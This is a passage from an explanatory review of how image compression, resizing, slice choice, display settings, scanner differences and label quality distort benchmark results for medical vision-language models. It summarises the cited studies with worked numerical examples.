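A PNG file preserves every pixel of the 8-bit picture. JPEG shrinks files by rounding off fine detail in small blocks of the image, and its quality setting controls how much is lost. *Think More or Look Again?* exported its MRI slices as JPEGs at quality 98, which is close to the maximum.

Compression research usually measures how closely the compressed image matches the original. *Deep learning-based compression of giga-resolution whole slide images* (2026) tested this on digitised tissue slides. Two newer formats, JPEG-2000 and JPEG-XL, matched the originals more closely than JPEG did, although the JPEG-2000 files were larger. A neural network produced files 42% smaller than JPEG's, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 36 decibels, which means a typical error of about 4 grey levels out of 255 (255/10^(36/20) ≈ 4). An error of that size would matter little for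 two tissues 19 levels apart, as in the soft-tissue window, but it nearly equals the 5-level difference between the same tissues in the lung window. These tests compared pixels and did not involve a VLM, so they do not measure how often compression changes a model's answer.

Resizing can remove a small finding. If a chest X-ray covers a width of 420 mm and software shrinks it to 448 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.94 mm and a 4 mm nodule is about 4 pixels wide. The same nodule is about 2 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image and 9 in an 896-pixel image. Many models set the image size automatically. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), a study of general-purpose VLMs, notes that LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and InstructBLIP resize every image to 336 or 224 pixels, while Llama-3.2 divides it into as many as four tiles of 560 pixels. Blur and noise hardly affected the first three models unless the testers added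 them after resizing, so shrinking can also hide image defects.

Some models also crop the image. If a model scales a chest X-ray 350 mm wide and 420 mm high to fit its input width and then keeps only the central square, it loses 35 mm at the top, where air from a collapsed lung often collects, and 35 mm at the bottom, where fluid often collects.

For downloadable models, testers can look up the resizing rules, as Yao and colleagues did for MedVision. They may not know the rules for commercial online services. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) measured how small a detail can be and still reach the model through several such services. Users send the full image, but some of the detail never reaches the model, and the models differ in how often they then give a confident wrong answer. The paper also cites work in which slight resizing changed how a model tiled an image and turned right answers into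 wrong ones.

Several teams have trained the same model at different resolutions:

- *Location-Aware Pretraining for Medical Difference Visual Question Answering* (2026) trained a model to describe changes between two chest X-rays. Its BLEU-4 score, which measures how many four-word sequences match the reference answer, was 0.384 at 224 pixels and 0.594 at 448.
- *Boosting Medical Visual Understanding From Multi-Granular Language Learning* (2025) compared 64, 128 and 512 pixels on portable X-rays, and performance rose at each step.
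- *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026) tested four sizes from 256 to 1,536 pixels on breast X-rays. Accuracy improved with resolution, but at 1,024 pixels training already took more than 77 GB of graphics memory, and at 1,536 it exceeded the 96 GB available.

Developers keep images small because larger ones take more memory. All three experiments trained a new model at each image size, so they show what a developer gains from higher resolution, but not how much a finished model loses when a tester sends it a smaller picture.

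Enlarging a small image does not bring back lost detail. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy trained and tested a classifier on chest X-rays from the public ChestMNIST collection, enlarged from 64 pixels across to 224. At 64 pixels, the 4 mm nodule from the earlier example is narrower than a single pixel. The classifier's AUROC was 0.643 for nodules and 0.830 for an enlarged heart, which is still visible at that size. Nodules are harder to detect at any image size, so resolution explains only part of the gap. A paper that states an input size of 224 pixels should also state the size of the source images.

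### Choosing slices from a volume

Many VLMs accept only single pictures, so testers have to choose slices from a CT or MRI scan. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 publications, concludes that a few slices can be enough when they contain the decisive evidence. Judging how far a tumour extends, or how two structures relate, requires the whole volume.

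*Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* took a slice every 5 mm, up to 48 per scan, and left out the first and last 10% of the scan's length. In a 300 mm scan, this removes 30 mm at each end. A 3 mm nodule can also fall between two of the remaining slices. Each slice went to the model as a separate request, and the highest "yes" probability on any slice became the answer for the scan. More slices therefore give the model more chances to raise a false alarm. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of normal slices, and its errors were independent, it would flag 38% of normal scans with 48 slices (1 − 0.99⁴⁸). Errors on neighbouring slices are usually related, so the real figure would be lower, but testing the same model with different slice spacing would still give different specificities.

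*DeepTumorVQA* instead placed five slices side by side in one image, usually 2,560 by 512 pixels. If a model shrinks this strip to 896 pixels across, each slice is only 179 pixels wide, and a 6 mm lesion that spanned 9 pixels on the original slice spans about 3. *DeepTumorVQA* chose the slices using an outline of the organ, which a doctor's upload would not include. It also provides the scans as compressed video, which shows more slices but loses some detail. A gap between a model's scores on the strip and on the video could come from the number of slices, the compression or how well the model handles video.

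Slice selection can also change a model's score without changing its answers. Glöckler and Ropinski had MedGemma judge all 240 slices of each CT and stored the answers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.288 over all the slices and 0.414 when calculated from the same answers over only the 30 slices that XGLASS ranked highest. The score rose because the finding was more common among those 30 slices. The increase shows that XGLASS finds useful slices, but a reader could easily mistake it for an improvement in MedGemma.

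### Layout and accompanying text

Two testers can send the same scan with the same window but arrange the pictures differently or send different text with them. In *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, Avelar (2026) measured how both choices affect quality control, the check that a scan is complete before anyone uses it.

Avelar took 60 pairs of chest CT series from a lung screening trial. Both series in a pair came from the same scan, so they covered the same part of the body. He damaged copies in three ways: cutting slices from one end, removing slices from the middle, and shifting the two series so that they covered different parts of the chest. With the undamaged pairs, this made 240 cases. Each model saw one front-view picture per series and had to accept or reject the pair.

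The pictures came in two layouts. The aligned layout put both series on a shared height scale, with missing parts in black. The native layout stacked the slices each series had, next to labels giving their positions, so a model had to notice the damage from the labels and the anatomy. Avelar also wrote a one-line summary of the DICOM header that falsely described damaged pairs as complete. The model saw this summary with the picture in some runs and after it had answered in others.

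The table gives results for Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-VL and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The last two columns count only damaged pairs that the model had correctly refused from the picture alone.

| Model and layout | Undamaged pairs wrongly refused, picture only | Damaged pairs admitted, false header with the picture | Damaged pairs admitted, false header after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
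| Nemotron, aligned | 17% | 43% | 100% |
| Nemotron, native | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| Haiku, aligned | 55% | 2% | 91% |
| Haiku, native | 38% | 35% | 99% |
| Sonnet, aligned | 33% | 0% | 21% |
| Sonnet, native | 2% | 1% | 74% |

Layout alone changed Sonnet's rate of false refusals from 33% to 2%. The timing of the header had an even larger effect on Haiku, which almost always relied on the aligned picture when both arrived together and almost always followed the header when it came later. A request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so simple pressure does not explain this. Telling the models to rely on the picture if it conflicted with the header cut reversals after a late header to 9% or less. The same pattern appeared in 24 real pairs with mismatched coverage that Avelar had not edited.

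A simple program that compared the pictures' pixels missed only 1 of 360 damaged views, so the damage was visible in the pictures. The study is limited because it used an artificial header summary, showed each series as a single picture, and tested no GPT or Gemini models. It also tested quality control, so the size of the effect on diagnosis is unknown. Benchmarks that send patient details or scan settings with an image should still state exactly what text they send and when, because the text and its timing are part of the input.

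### Text and marks inside the picture

Some text and markings are part of the pixels. A chest X-ray may carry a side marker or the word "portable", and a teaching image may have an arrow pointing at the tumour. A screenshot from a hospital's viewing software adds more, such as measurements a radiologist has already drawn. Rendering directly from the DICOM pixels leaves out what the viewer adds but keeps anything burned into the image.

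In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets for text that gave away or strongly suggested the answer. They identified 65 high-risk cases, or 0.8% of the questions, and judged that only 15 of them could be repaired directly. Even if a model got all 65 right by reading the text, its overall accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point. A small benchmark built from teaching files could have a much larger share of such questions.

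Arrows, circles and other manual marks or overlays were far more common, appearing in 4,970 images. To test whether models depended on them, Wang and colleagues used AI image editing to remove the marks from the images in 200 questions and ran each version ten times. Accuracy fell by 3.75 points for Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba, and by 3.55 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Other models often mentioned the marks but lost little accuracy without them.

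A benchmark builder cannot delete every mark, because some questions depend on them, such as "What does the arrow show?" A chest tube may be a legitimate finding in one question and a clue to the diagnosis in another. Cropping the edges of an image removes much of the text but may also remove anatomy. Wang and colleagues recommend repairing a question only when the edit preserves its medical content, and otherwise removing or redesigning it.

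### One rendering, each model's own, or several

Benchmark builders can send every model the same picture. *Think More or Look Again?* used one export procedure for all three of its patient groups so that differences between datasets would reflect the models' reasoning and not how the images were prepared. A single procedure is also easy to publish and repeat. But identical files do not guarantee identical input, because each model still resizes, crops or tiles what it receives. A single rendering can also favour some models. For example, a CT slice sent to MedGemma 1.5 in one grey window differs from the three-window slices its developers prepared.

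Using each model's recommended rendering avoids this mismatch. *The LUMirage* (2025), a study of software that aligns brain scans, warns that neural networks may perform poorly when the preprocessing differs from that used in training. *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?* (2026) followed the developers' code for seven models, which produced very different inputs. One family of models received 32 layers of 256 by 256 voxels, another model 240 layers of 480 by 480, and two more 85 separate slices. If a 30 cm scan has to fit into 32 layers, each layer covers more than 9 mm, enough to blur a 6 mm nodule into the surrounding lung. A model that misses such a nodule may have a poor encoder, or the preprocessing may have removed the nodule before the encoder received the image. This distinction matters a great deal to a researcher comparing how well models interpret images, but hardly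 at all to a hospital choosing a product, because it would use the model with that input anyway.

A tester can also render each scan in several ways and report the spread of scores. If model A beats model B by 3 points in one window but loses by 2 in another, the ranking depends on the window, which a single score would not show. The main drawback is the number of requests. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* needed 4,772 requests per model for 100 CT scans, and three renderings would triple that. Reporting only each model's best result on the test cases would also inflate its score, because some of the difference between renderings is chance. A tester who wants the best rendering for each model should choose it on separate cases.

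*ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) makes rendering part of the test. AI agents operate a radiology viewer and request images through one of six named pipelines, including a lung window, a soft-tissue window, a breast MRI setting and nearly raw 16-bit values. The task description names the expected pipeline, and an agent loses points for an unsuitable choice, such as a CT window on an MRI scan. The penalty is small, because the quality of an agent's tool settings makes up only 6% of the total score. The log is more useful, because it records which rendering each agent requested before it answered.

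ABRA also tested whether models can recognise an image's modality or the window applied to it. Ten models completed 99 tasks, choosing from four or five options in each. Scores ranged from 43% for Mistral Large 3 to 88% for Gemma 4, and GPT-5.4 scored 83%. Testers therefore cannot rely on a model to notice that it has received the wrong window.

The most informative practical way to compare models is probably to test each one on both a fixed rendering shared by all models and its own rendering, then publish both sets of scores and the code. If the ranking is the same under both, rendering is unlikely to explain it. If the ranking changes, the result depends on how the testers prepared the images. The code also shows details that a name such as "soft-tissue window" doesn't specify.

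## Measuring how much the device changes a model's answers

A model may give the same answer despite a colour shift that any pathologist would notice, or a different answer because of a difference in noise that nobody can see. Researchers measure the device's effect in three ways. In a paired rescan, they image the same patient or specimen on several devices, so that only the device differs. In simulated degradation, they alter test images with software, for example by adding blur. They can also compare a model's results on existing images from different devices.

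| Design | What stays the same | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired rescan | The patient or specimen, and the right answer | The device | Hard to arrange with living patients |
| Simulated degradation | The patient and the original image | Whatever the filter alters | A filter may not resemble any real device |
| Existing cases | Only what the tester manages to match | The device, and often the hospital, patients and labels | Confounding |

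Pairing also needs fewer cases. Suppose a model is right on 80% of cases from one scanner and 75% from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 1,090 different patients per scanner. If the same specimens go through both scanners, and the model is right on one scan but wrong on the other for 10% of them, about 310 specimens are enough. Pairing removes chance differences between two groups of patients, which would otherwise make the scanner's effect harder to detect.

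### The same specimen on several scanners

Tissue slides suit paired rescans because the same glass slide can be scanned on several devices without damage. A second CT scan exposes a patient to more radiation, and the patient's condition may change between scans.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners from five makers, and repeated the scans on one scanner at half the magnification. The task was to predict from the image whether the tumour had an EGFR mutation, which laboratory tests had already established. Five image encoders processed small tiles of each slide, and a small classifier, trained on 1,144 public slides, turned their output into a score.

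For each specimen, the team took the standard deviation of its scores across the scanners and divided it by the size of their mean. Averaging over all *M* specimens gives the coefficient of variation (CoV):

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\sigma_m}{|\mu_m|}$$

A CoV of zero means the score was the same for every scanner. The results below are for the 224 specimens kept for testing.

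| Encoder | AUROC for the mutation | CoV across six scanners | CoV across two magnifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.389 | 0.158 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.401 | 0.116 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.443 | 0.125 |
| GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.450 | 0.174 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.324 | 0.117 |

The scores clearly depend on the scanner, but the CoV does not give the number of patients whose result would change. The scores are logits, which are zero when the predicted probability is 50%. A specimen with a mean logit of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has a CoV of 0.2. Its probability mostly stays between 83% and 92%, and the answer is "mutated" on every scanner. If the mean logit were 0.2 with the same standard deviation, the CoV would be 2 and the probability would range from about 45% to 65%, so the answer could flip. A few borderline specimens can therefore dominate the average CoV.

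Carloni and colleagues also used paired scans to reduce the effect. They trained a small extra network to give similar outputs for the same specimen on different scanners and different outputs for different specimens on the same scanner. The CoV across scanners fell by 69% for Phikon but only 8% for GigaPath, and the AUROC rose slightly for all five encoders. Training on a varied set of scanners worked best, while combinations that included both Leica models often did worst. They point out that Hamamatsu scanners dominate in Asia, and Leica and Philips lead in America, so a model that handles one maker's images poorly could perform worse across a region.

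AUROC can stay the same even when a change of device alters a model's answers. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a comparison of identical slides on different devices in which AUROC stayed largely stable while calibration shifted. Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose two cancers score 0.7 and 0.6 on one scanner, and two benign samples score 0.4 and 0.3. If a second scanner adds 0.15 to every score, the AUROC is 1 on both scanners because the order does not change. But with a threshold of 0.5, the benign sample that now scores 0.55 becomes a false alarm. In the same comparison, larger encoders and encoders trained on more images were not reliably more robust.

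Scanning the same slide on different devices isolates the scanner's effect. Hou and Huang (2026) did this in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* using SCORPION, a collection of 48 slides with ten matched regions on each, scanned on five devices. They measured the distance between an encoder's embeddings of two scans of the same region, then trained a correction on the pairs. The correction reduced the distance by 16% to 39%, depending on the encoder and on whether the scanner had appeared in training. More than 90% of that reduction remained when the correction relied on other slides from the same scanner, so much of a scanner's effect seems to be the same across slides.

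SCORPION contains no clinical grades, and Hou and Huang caution that a shorter distance does not prove that diagnoses stay the same. All five scanners imaged the same slides, so the data don't capture differences in how laboratories cut and stain tissue.

PLISM, another public collection, varies both the stain and the scanner. It holds neighbouring slices of 46 types of human tissue, stained with 13 versions of the standard pathology stain and imaged on seven scanners, in all 91 combinations. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* used it for a matching test. Given a tile from one combination, an encoder had to pick out the same piece of tissue from 256 tiles in another. Seven encoders succeeded 75% to 98% of the time when the scanner changed and 56% to 83% of the time when the stain changed. Every encoder did worse across stains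 than across scanners, partly because neighbouring slices do not contain exactly the same cells. Even so, a hospital that compares its scanner with the one in a published test should also compare its staining.

All these experiments test image encoders, with at most a small classifier on top. None compares a text-generating VLM's replies to two scans of the same specimen. They therefore cannot show whether a shift in the encoder's output would leave the reply unchanged or change a borderline case from "yes" to "no".

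In a simple paired test of a text-writing model, the tester would send both scans of each specimen with the same prompt, compare accuracy and count the answers that change. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about 300 specimens and gets 240 right on each scanner. If 18 are right only on the first scanner and 18 only on the second, accuracy is 80% both times, but 36 specimens (12%) get a different answer. The tester should also send the identical file twice, because a model whose replies involve chance may change some answers anyway. If 10% of answers change between identical files, the scanner explains little of the 12%.

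Radiology also has some paired images. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) provides CT scans of one body-like phantom from 13 scanners by four makers, at doses from 1 to 14 milligray. A phantom has a single anatomy, so it can show how scanners differ but not how the effect varies between patients. The lung screening archive that Krishnan and colleagues used partly fills this gap because it has paired sharp and smooth reconstructions from many patients. Testers could give both versions to a VLM without rescanning anyone, but this would measure the effect of one setting, not of the whole scanner.

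### Imitating a worse device with software

Researchers have run far more tests with filters on VLMs that write text. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 40 kinds of image change. Twelve apply to any picture, such as noise, blur, JPEG compression and rotation. The other 28 imitate faults of particular modalities, such as metal streaks on CT, ghost images on MRI and acoustic shadows on ultrasound.

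The team used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to set the strength of the changes so that they were comparable. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures patch by patch, and identical pictures score 1. The mildest of the five levels had an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98, and the most severe had 0.50 to 0.59. For each change, a program searched for the setting that reached the intended level.

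Five VLMs then performed three tasks, with 500 samples per task. On question answering, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on the original images (67.0%) and the largest drop (36.1 percentage points). GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points, and MedGemma lost 3.1. Robustness can differ between tasks, however. MedGemma needed extra training to draw a box around a finding, and its score on that task fell from 65.4% to 22.3%. The scores for written captions barely changed, but they count shared word sequences, so a caption that keeps its usual phrasing can still score well when it gets the finding wrong.

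Two of the paper's figures cannot cover the same models and levels of severity. The losses of Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma add up to about 45 points, so the average over five models is about 9 points even if the other two lost nothing. But the paper reports a loss of about 8 points from the most damaging filters, the two kinds of blur, and an average over all filters cannot exceed the loss from the worst one. The ranking of the filters may therefore be unreliable.

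MedGemma may also have lost little accuracy on questions because it draws much of its answer from their wording, which doesn't change when the image gets worse. This is a serious possibility, given the finding that VLMs' answers persist after software erases the lesion. A tester could check by sending the questions without images. If accuracy hardly drops, the model's low sensitivity to blur is little evidence of how well it interprets images.

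In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested five artefacts: noise, patient motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation. They set the strength of each by clinical usefulness, so a weak artefact left the image readable and a strong one made it impossible to judge. They used 200 images each of brain MRI, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to make cross-sections of the retina. Half the images in each set were normal, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

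The paper reports losses relative to the starting accuracy, so a fall from 70% to 50% counts as 28.6% and not as 20 points. Converting the average losses back gives smaller numbers:

| Images | Accuracy on originals | Relative change with weak artefacts | Approximate accuracy with weak artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 62% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 55% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 54% |

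The averages hide large effects in both directions. BiomedCLIP, an image-text matching model, had the best accuracy on the original chest X-rays, at 76.0%, but weak noise reduced it to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Cropping the MRI scans raised the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13% in relative terms, to 73.9%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that cropping removed empty background and made the tumour more prominent.

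The team counted refusals as wrong answers, and some models answered more questions about the altered MRI scans than about the originals. Part of a model's gain or loss may therefore reflect a change in how often it refused rather than in how well it interpreted the scans.

When strong artefacts make an image unusable, the model should say so. The models did this for 19% of the MRI scans, 13% of the OCT images and 12% of the X-rays. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of a set of badly distorted MRI scans when it could answer freely, but only 5% when the prompt restricted it to a category such as "normal" or "diseased". A benchmark that accepts only "yes" or "no" therefore prevents the model from warning the user about a bad scan.

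*Beyond the Hype* (Nan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) preceded these studies and introduced RadVUQA, a benchmark of questions about CT and MRI scans. One part of the benchmark, called "unharmonized", combined 250 chest CT images with copies that had blur, noise, lower resolution, and altered contrast or sharpness. GPT-4o's scores on open questions stayed between 2.80 and 3.04 on a five-point scale, whichever filter was applied. The paper also reports that the share of Gemini's answers with irrelevant or invented content rose from 0.7% to 24.28%. But the 0.7% is an average over five types of question about whole-body CT scans, while the 24.28% covers only questions about the anatomy in chest images, so the rise may come from the different questions and images as well as from the filters.

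A filter applied to a finished image only roughly reproduces what a scanner does. Lowering the dose of a CT scan adds noise to the raw measurements, and reconstruction turns that noise into streaks and a grainy texture that depend on the kernel and the patient's size. Adding independent noise to each pixel of a PNG file produces a different pattern, and it cannot restore detail that the window has already turned black or white. Changing the scanner usually alters sharpness, noise and contrast together, whereas Cheng and colleagues applied one artefact at a time, which they list as a limitation. Tests in *Believing Is Seeing* showed that resizing can also hide a filter's effect.

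Equal SSIM scores also don't mean equal harm to the patient. Suppose a filter erases a nodule 9 pixels wide from a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels and changes nothing else. SSIM is usually calculated in patches 11 pixels wide. Only patches that touch the nodule change, and their centres cover at most 19 by 19 pixels, or 0.14% of the image. Even if the similarity in all of them dropped to zero, the SSIM would be about 0.999, too high to count as even the mildest level in MedFM-Robust. A uniform change in contrast could lower SSIM much more and leave the nodule clearly visible.

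Cheng and colleagues' tests on real defects offer some support for using artificial filters. They asked models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from DDR, a collection from 147 Chinese hospitals that includes poor images. Most models were less accurate on poor but readable photographs than on good ones. MedGemma's accuracy fell by 41% in relative terms and its specificity by 77.5%. This shows that the weakness is not merely a product of artificial filters. The test is more realistic than applying filters, but its good and poor photographs show different people, whereas a filter lets researchers compare the same photograph with and without a defect.

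Filters are most useful as a stress test. If a model changes its diagnosis after a mild blur that would not trouble a radiologist, its developers have something to fix, even if no scanner produces exactly that blur. A loss of 36 points under MedFM-Robust's filters does not mean that a hospital with an older scanner should expect the same loss. To estimate the loss from real scanners, a tester could measure how much noise and sharpness vary between them, for example with the 13-scanner phantom data, and keep the filters within that range. The models in these experiments are also old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones.

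### Sorting existing cases by device

Most benchmarks contain images from many devices, so comparing results by device takes little extra work. But hospitals do not assign patients to scanners at random, so a difference in accuracy between devices may come from the patients. Suppose a model is right on 90% of X-rays from an outpatient clinic and 70% of those from an intensive care unit, whichever machine took them. If 80% of maker P's images come from the clinic, the model's accuracy on them is 86%. If only 20% of maker Q's images do, its accuracy on those is 74%. A table by maker would show a 12-point gap even though the machines have no effect. Comparing P with Q separately within each setting removes the gap. If every image from Q came from intensive care, the tester could not compare the two makers within the clinic.

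Chest CT benchmarks have the same problem. CT-RATE comes from one hospital, and RAD-ChestCT comes from Duke University's health system in the United States. *GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs on both for 11 image-text models, mostly as the models' developers had reported them. Every model scored 7 to 10 points lower on RAD-ChestCT. The GreenRFM model, which was trained on CT-RATE, fell from 84.8% to 78.0%.

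Differences between scanner makers could explain part of this gap, but so could differences in patients, settings or labels. *RadAgent* describes both collections as varied in scanners, settings and reconstruction, so neither represents a single type of machine. Comparing the two averages would not isolate the maker's effect even if most scans in one collection came from one maker and most in the other came from a rival. A tester would need to know the maker of each scan and have enough scans from the same maker in both collections.

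The test data for *Merlin* (2024), a model for abdominal CT, show how closely hospital and scanner maker can coincide. About 60% of the scans in the internal test set came from GE machines and 40% from Siemens. At one outside site, 95% came from Canon, and at another nearly all came from GE. The developers attribute slightly different results at one hospital to the way its radiologists write reports, and suggest that the scanners made the task harder at the Canon site. Both explanations are plausible, but comparing whole sites can't test either.

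Li and colleagues studied what a model lacks when it moves to a new hospital. They tested a version of GreenRFM trained on abdominal scans from Stanford at a hospital in Anhui, China, where its AUROC was 70.5%. Adjusting only a few parameters that rescale the signals inside the network, a common way to adapt to a new scanner or protocol, raised it to 71.4%. Training a simple new classifier on the hospital's own labels, with the network unchanged, raised it to 76.8%, and retraining the whole model locally gave 82.1%.

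They conclude that local reporting habits matter more here than scanners do. The order of the gains supports this, but they note that the steps do not isolate single causes. A classifier trained on local scans can also learn to compensate for the local scanners, so some of the gain credited to reporting may come from adapting to the scanners.

Comparing scanner makers within one collection removes some of the confounding. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) did this for six public CT and MRI collections, for example by comparing GE and Siemens scans in a breast MRI collection from Duke. The comparison is more convincing for the paper's kidney CT scans, which all came from one institution in Minnesota, than for its lung CT scans, which came from seven. Some confounding can remain even within one hospital, for example if the newest scanner is used for the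 most complicated patients.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, examined how the encoder Phikon-v2 arranges lymph node images from five Dutch centres, three of which used the same 3DHistech scanner model. Images from those three centres formed a single cluster, and images from the other two, which each used a different scanner, formed separate clusters. The images did not group by the presence of cancer. The three hospitals surely differ in staining and patients, so their overlap suggests that the scanner had the larger influence. For the other two centres, the effects of scanner and hospital can't be separated.

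After further training on scanner and stain variation, images clustered by cancer instead of by centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* says that Filiot and colleagues did not publish enough of their method for anyone to repeat it.

For chest X-rays, the view is often a bigger concern than the device maker. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained models on each of four large collections and tested them on the other three. It used only standing images with the beam entering from the back, because the view is a known cause of poor transfer. This keeps differences in the share of bedside images from being mistaken for differences between hospitals, but machines, patients and labels still vary together across the collections.

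Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, measured how collection, view and findings influence 18 public image encoders, including those of MedGemma and LLaVA-Med. They did not examine the models' answers. For each X-ray, they compared the ten images that one encoder placed closest to it with the ten that a second encoder placed closest. On average, the two lists shared less than one image in ten. They then examined which properties of an X-ray best predict how much the encoders agree about it.

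| Property of the X-ray | Share of variation in agreement explained alone | Share explained beyond the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Source collection | 48.3% | 13.8% |
| View | 35.9% | 1.7% |
| Sex and age | 15.4% | 1.4% |
| Findings | 10.4% | 0.7% |

The collection and the view explain much more than the findings do. The last column shows how much they overlap. Once the collection, the patient's sex and age, and the findings are accounted for, the view adds only 1.7%, because some collections contain mostly one view. The highest agreement was on a collection of children's X-rays from Vietnam, where age and hospital also coincide.

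In a separate test on 20,000 X-rays from 79 American sites, the team found that a simple classifier could identify the machine's manufacturer from an encoder's output 85.7% of the time, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common of the 15 manufacturers. The encoders therefore retain a lot of information about the machine. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) applies a similar technique to an image-text model, with X-rays divided by sex, scanner and the presence of a chest drain. Such information is dangerous when it correlates with a diagnosis, because a model can then use the machine or the drain as a shortcut.

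Yet Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found no pair of encoders whose agreement differed significantly between images from one manufacturer and images from several. This is some evidence that differences between manufacturers do not make encoders disagree more, but a VLM's answers could still vary from device to device. Two encoders could both miss a faint pneumothorax on one manufacturer's images and still agree as much as they do on other images. To find out, a tester would have to compare the VLM's answers with a reference standard separately for each manufacturer, ideally within the same hospital and view.

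## Making labels from different datasets mean the same thing

Comparing a model's accuracy across scanners or hospitals only works if the reference labels mean the same thing everywhere. Suppose radiologists at hospital A report every slightly enlarged heart, and those at hospital B report only severe cases. A model that flags all enlarged hearts will seem to raise more false alarms at hospital B, even if both hospitals use the same machine and treat similar patients.

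### Where labels come from

Testers can get labels by asking radiologists to read the images, using software to extract findings from existing reports, or taking the diagnosis codes that hospitals record for billing and statistics. Labels from any of these sources may not match what the image shows.

Reading the images is the most direct method, but radiologists often disagree with each other. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists each labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without seeing the reports or the patients' histories. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

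$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two readers each call 10% of X-rays abnormal and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. On the Cambridge X-rays, kappa was 0.67 for pleural effusion but only 0.15 for atelectasis, the partial collapse of lung tissue. The team used a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between "uncertain" and "positive" as smaller than one between "negative" and "positive".

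Labeling software can misread reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a MIMIC-CXR report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the X-ray is labeled positive for pneumonia. Newer language models can find many such errors. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) had GPT-5.4 relabel 24,446 reports from CT-RATE, a chest CT collection. The new labels matched the released ones 96.4% of the time, and when radiologists checked 97 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-5.4 in 72. CT-RATE labels 18 findings per scan, so if those 97 cases are typical of the disagreements, the released data have about one wrong label for every two scans (18 × 3.6% × 74% ≈ 0.5).

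A diagnosis code describes a whole hospital stay and may rest on blood tests or a later scan. A patient with a pneumonia code may have had a clear chest X-ray on the first day. If a benchmark uses the code to label that X-ray, it will mark a model wrong for correctly answering that the image shows no pneumonia.

### Findings that radiologists leave out of reports

Even perfect software cannot extract a finding that the radiologist did not write down. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, measured how often this happens with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in MIMIC-CXR. Radiologists reviewed 2,160 non-portable X-rays of inpatients outside intensive care and found cardiomegaly in 1,080. The dataset's labels were positive for only 14 of those 1,080, even though the team counted uncertain labels as positive.

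Radiologists had ruled out an enlarged heart in 55 of the 1,066 missed cases. They had not mentioned it in the other 1,011, and 979 of those X-rays had the label "No Finding". Two labelling programs gave identical results, so agreement between programs does not show that their labels match the image. Kappa between the dataset's labels and the radiologists' review was 0.011 for cardiomegaly, 0.120 for atelectasis and 0.319 for pleural effusion.

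The paper also reports that nearly half of the X-rays labelled "No Finding" (979 of 1,998) showed cardiomegaly. This figure partly reflects the study's design, because the team matched the positive cases with an equal number of negative ones. The 1,080 positives came from a pool of 14,200 relabelled examinations. If they were all the positives in that pool, the rate there was about 8%, and the share among ordinary "No Finding" X-rays would be far below half. Matching does not affect the 14 out of 1,080, although radiologists might mention the heart more often in sicker patients, whom the study left out.

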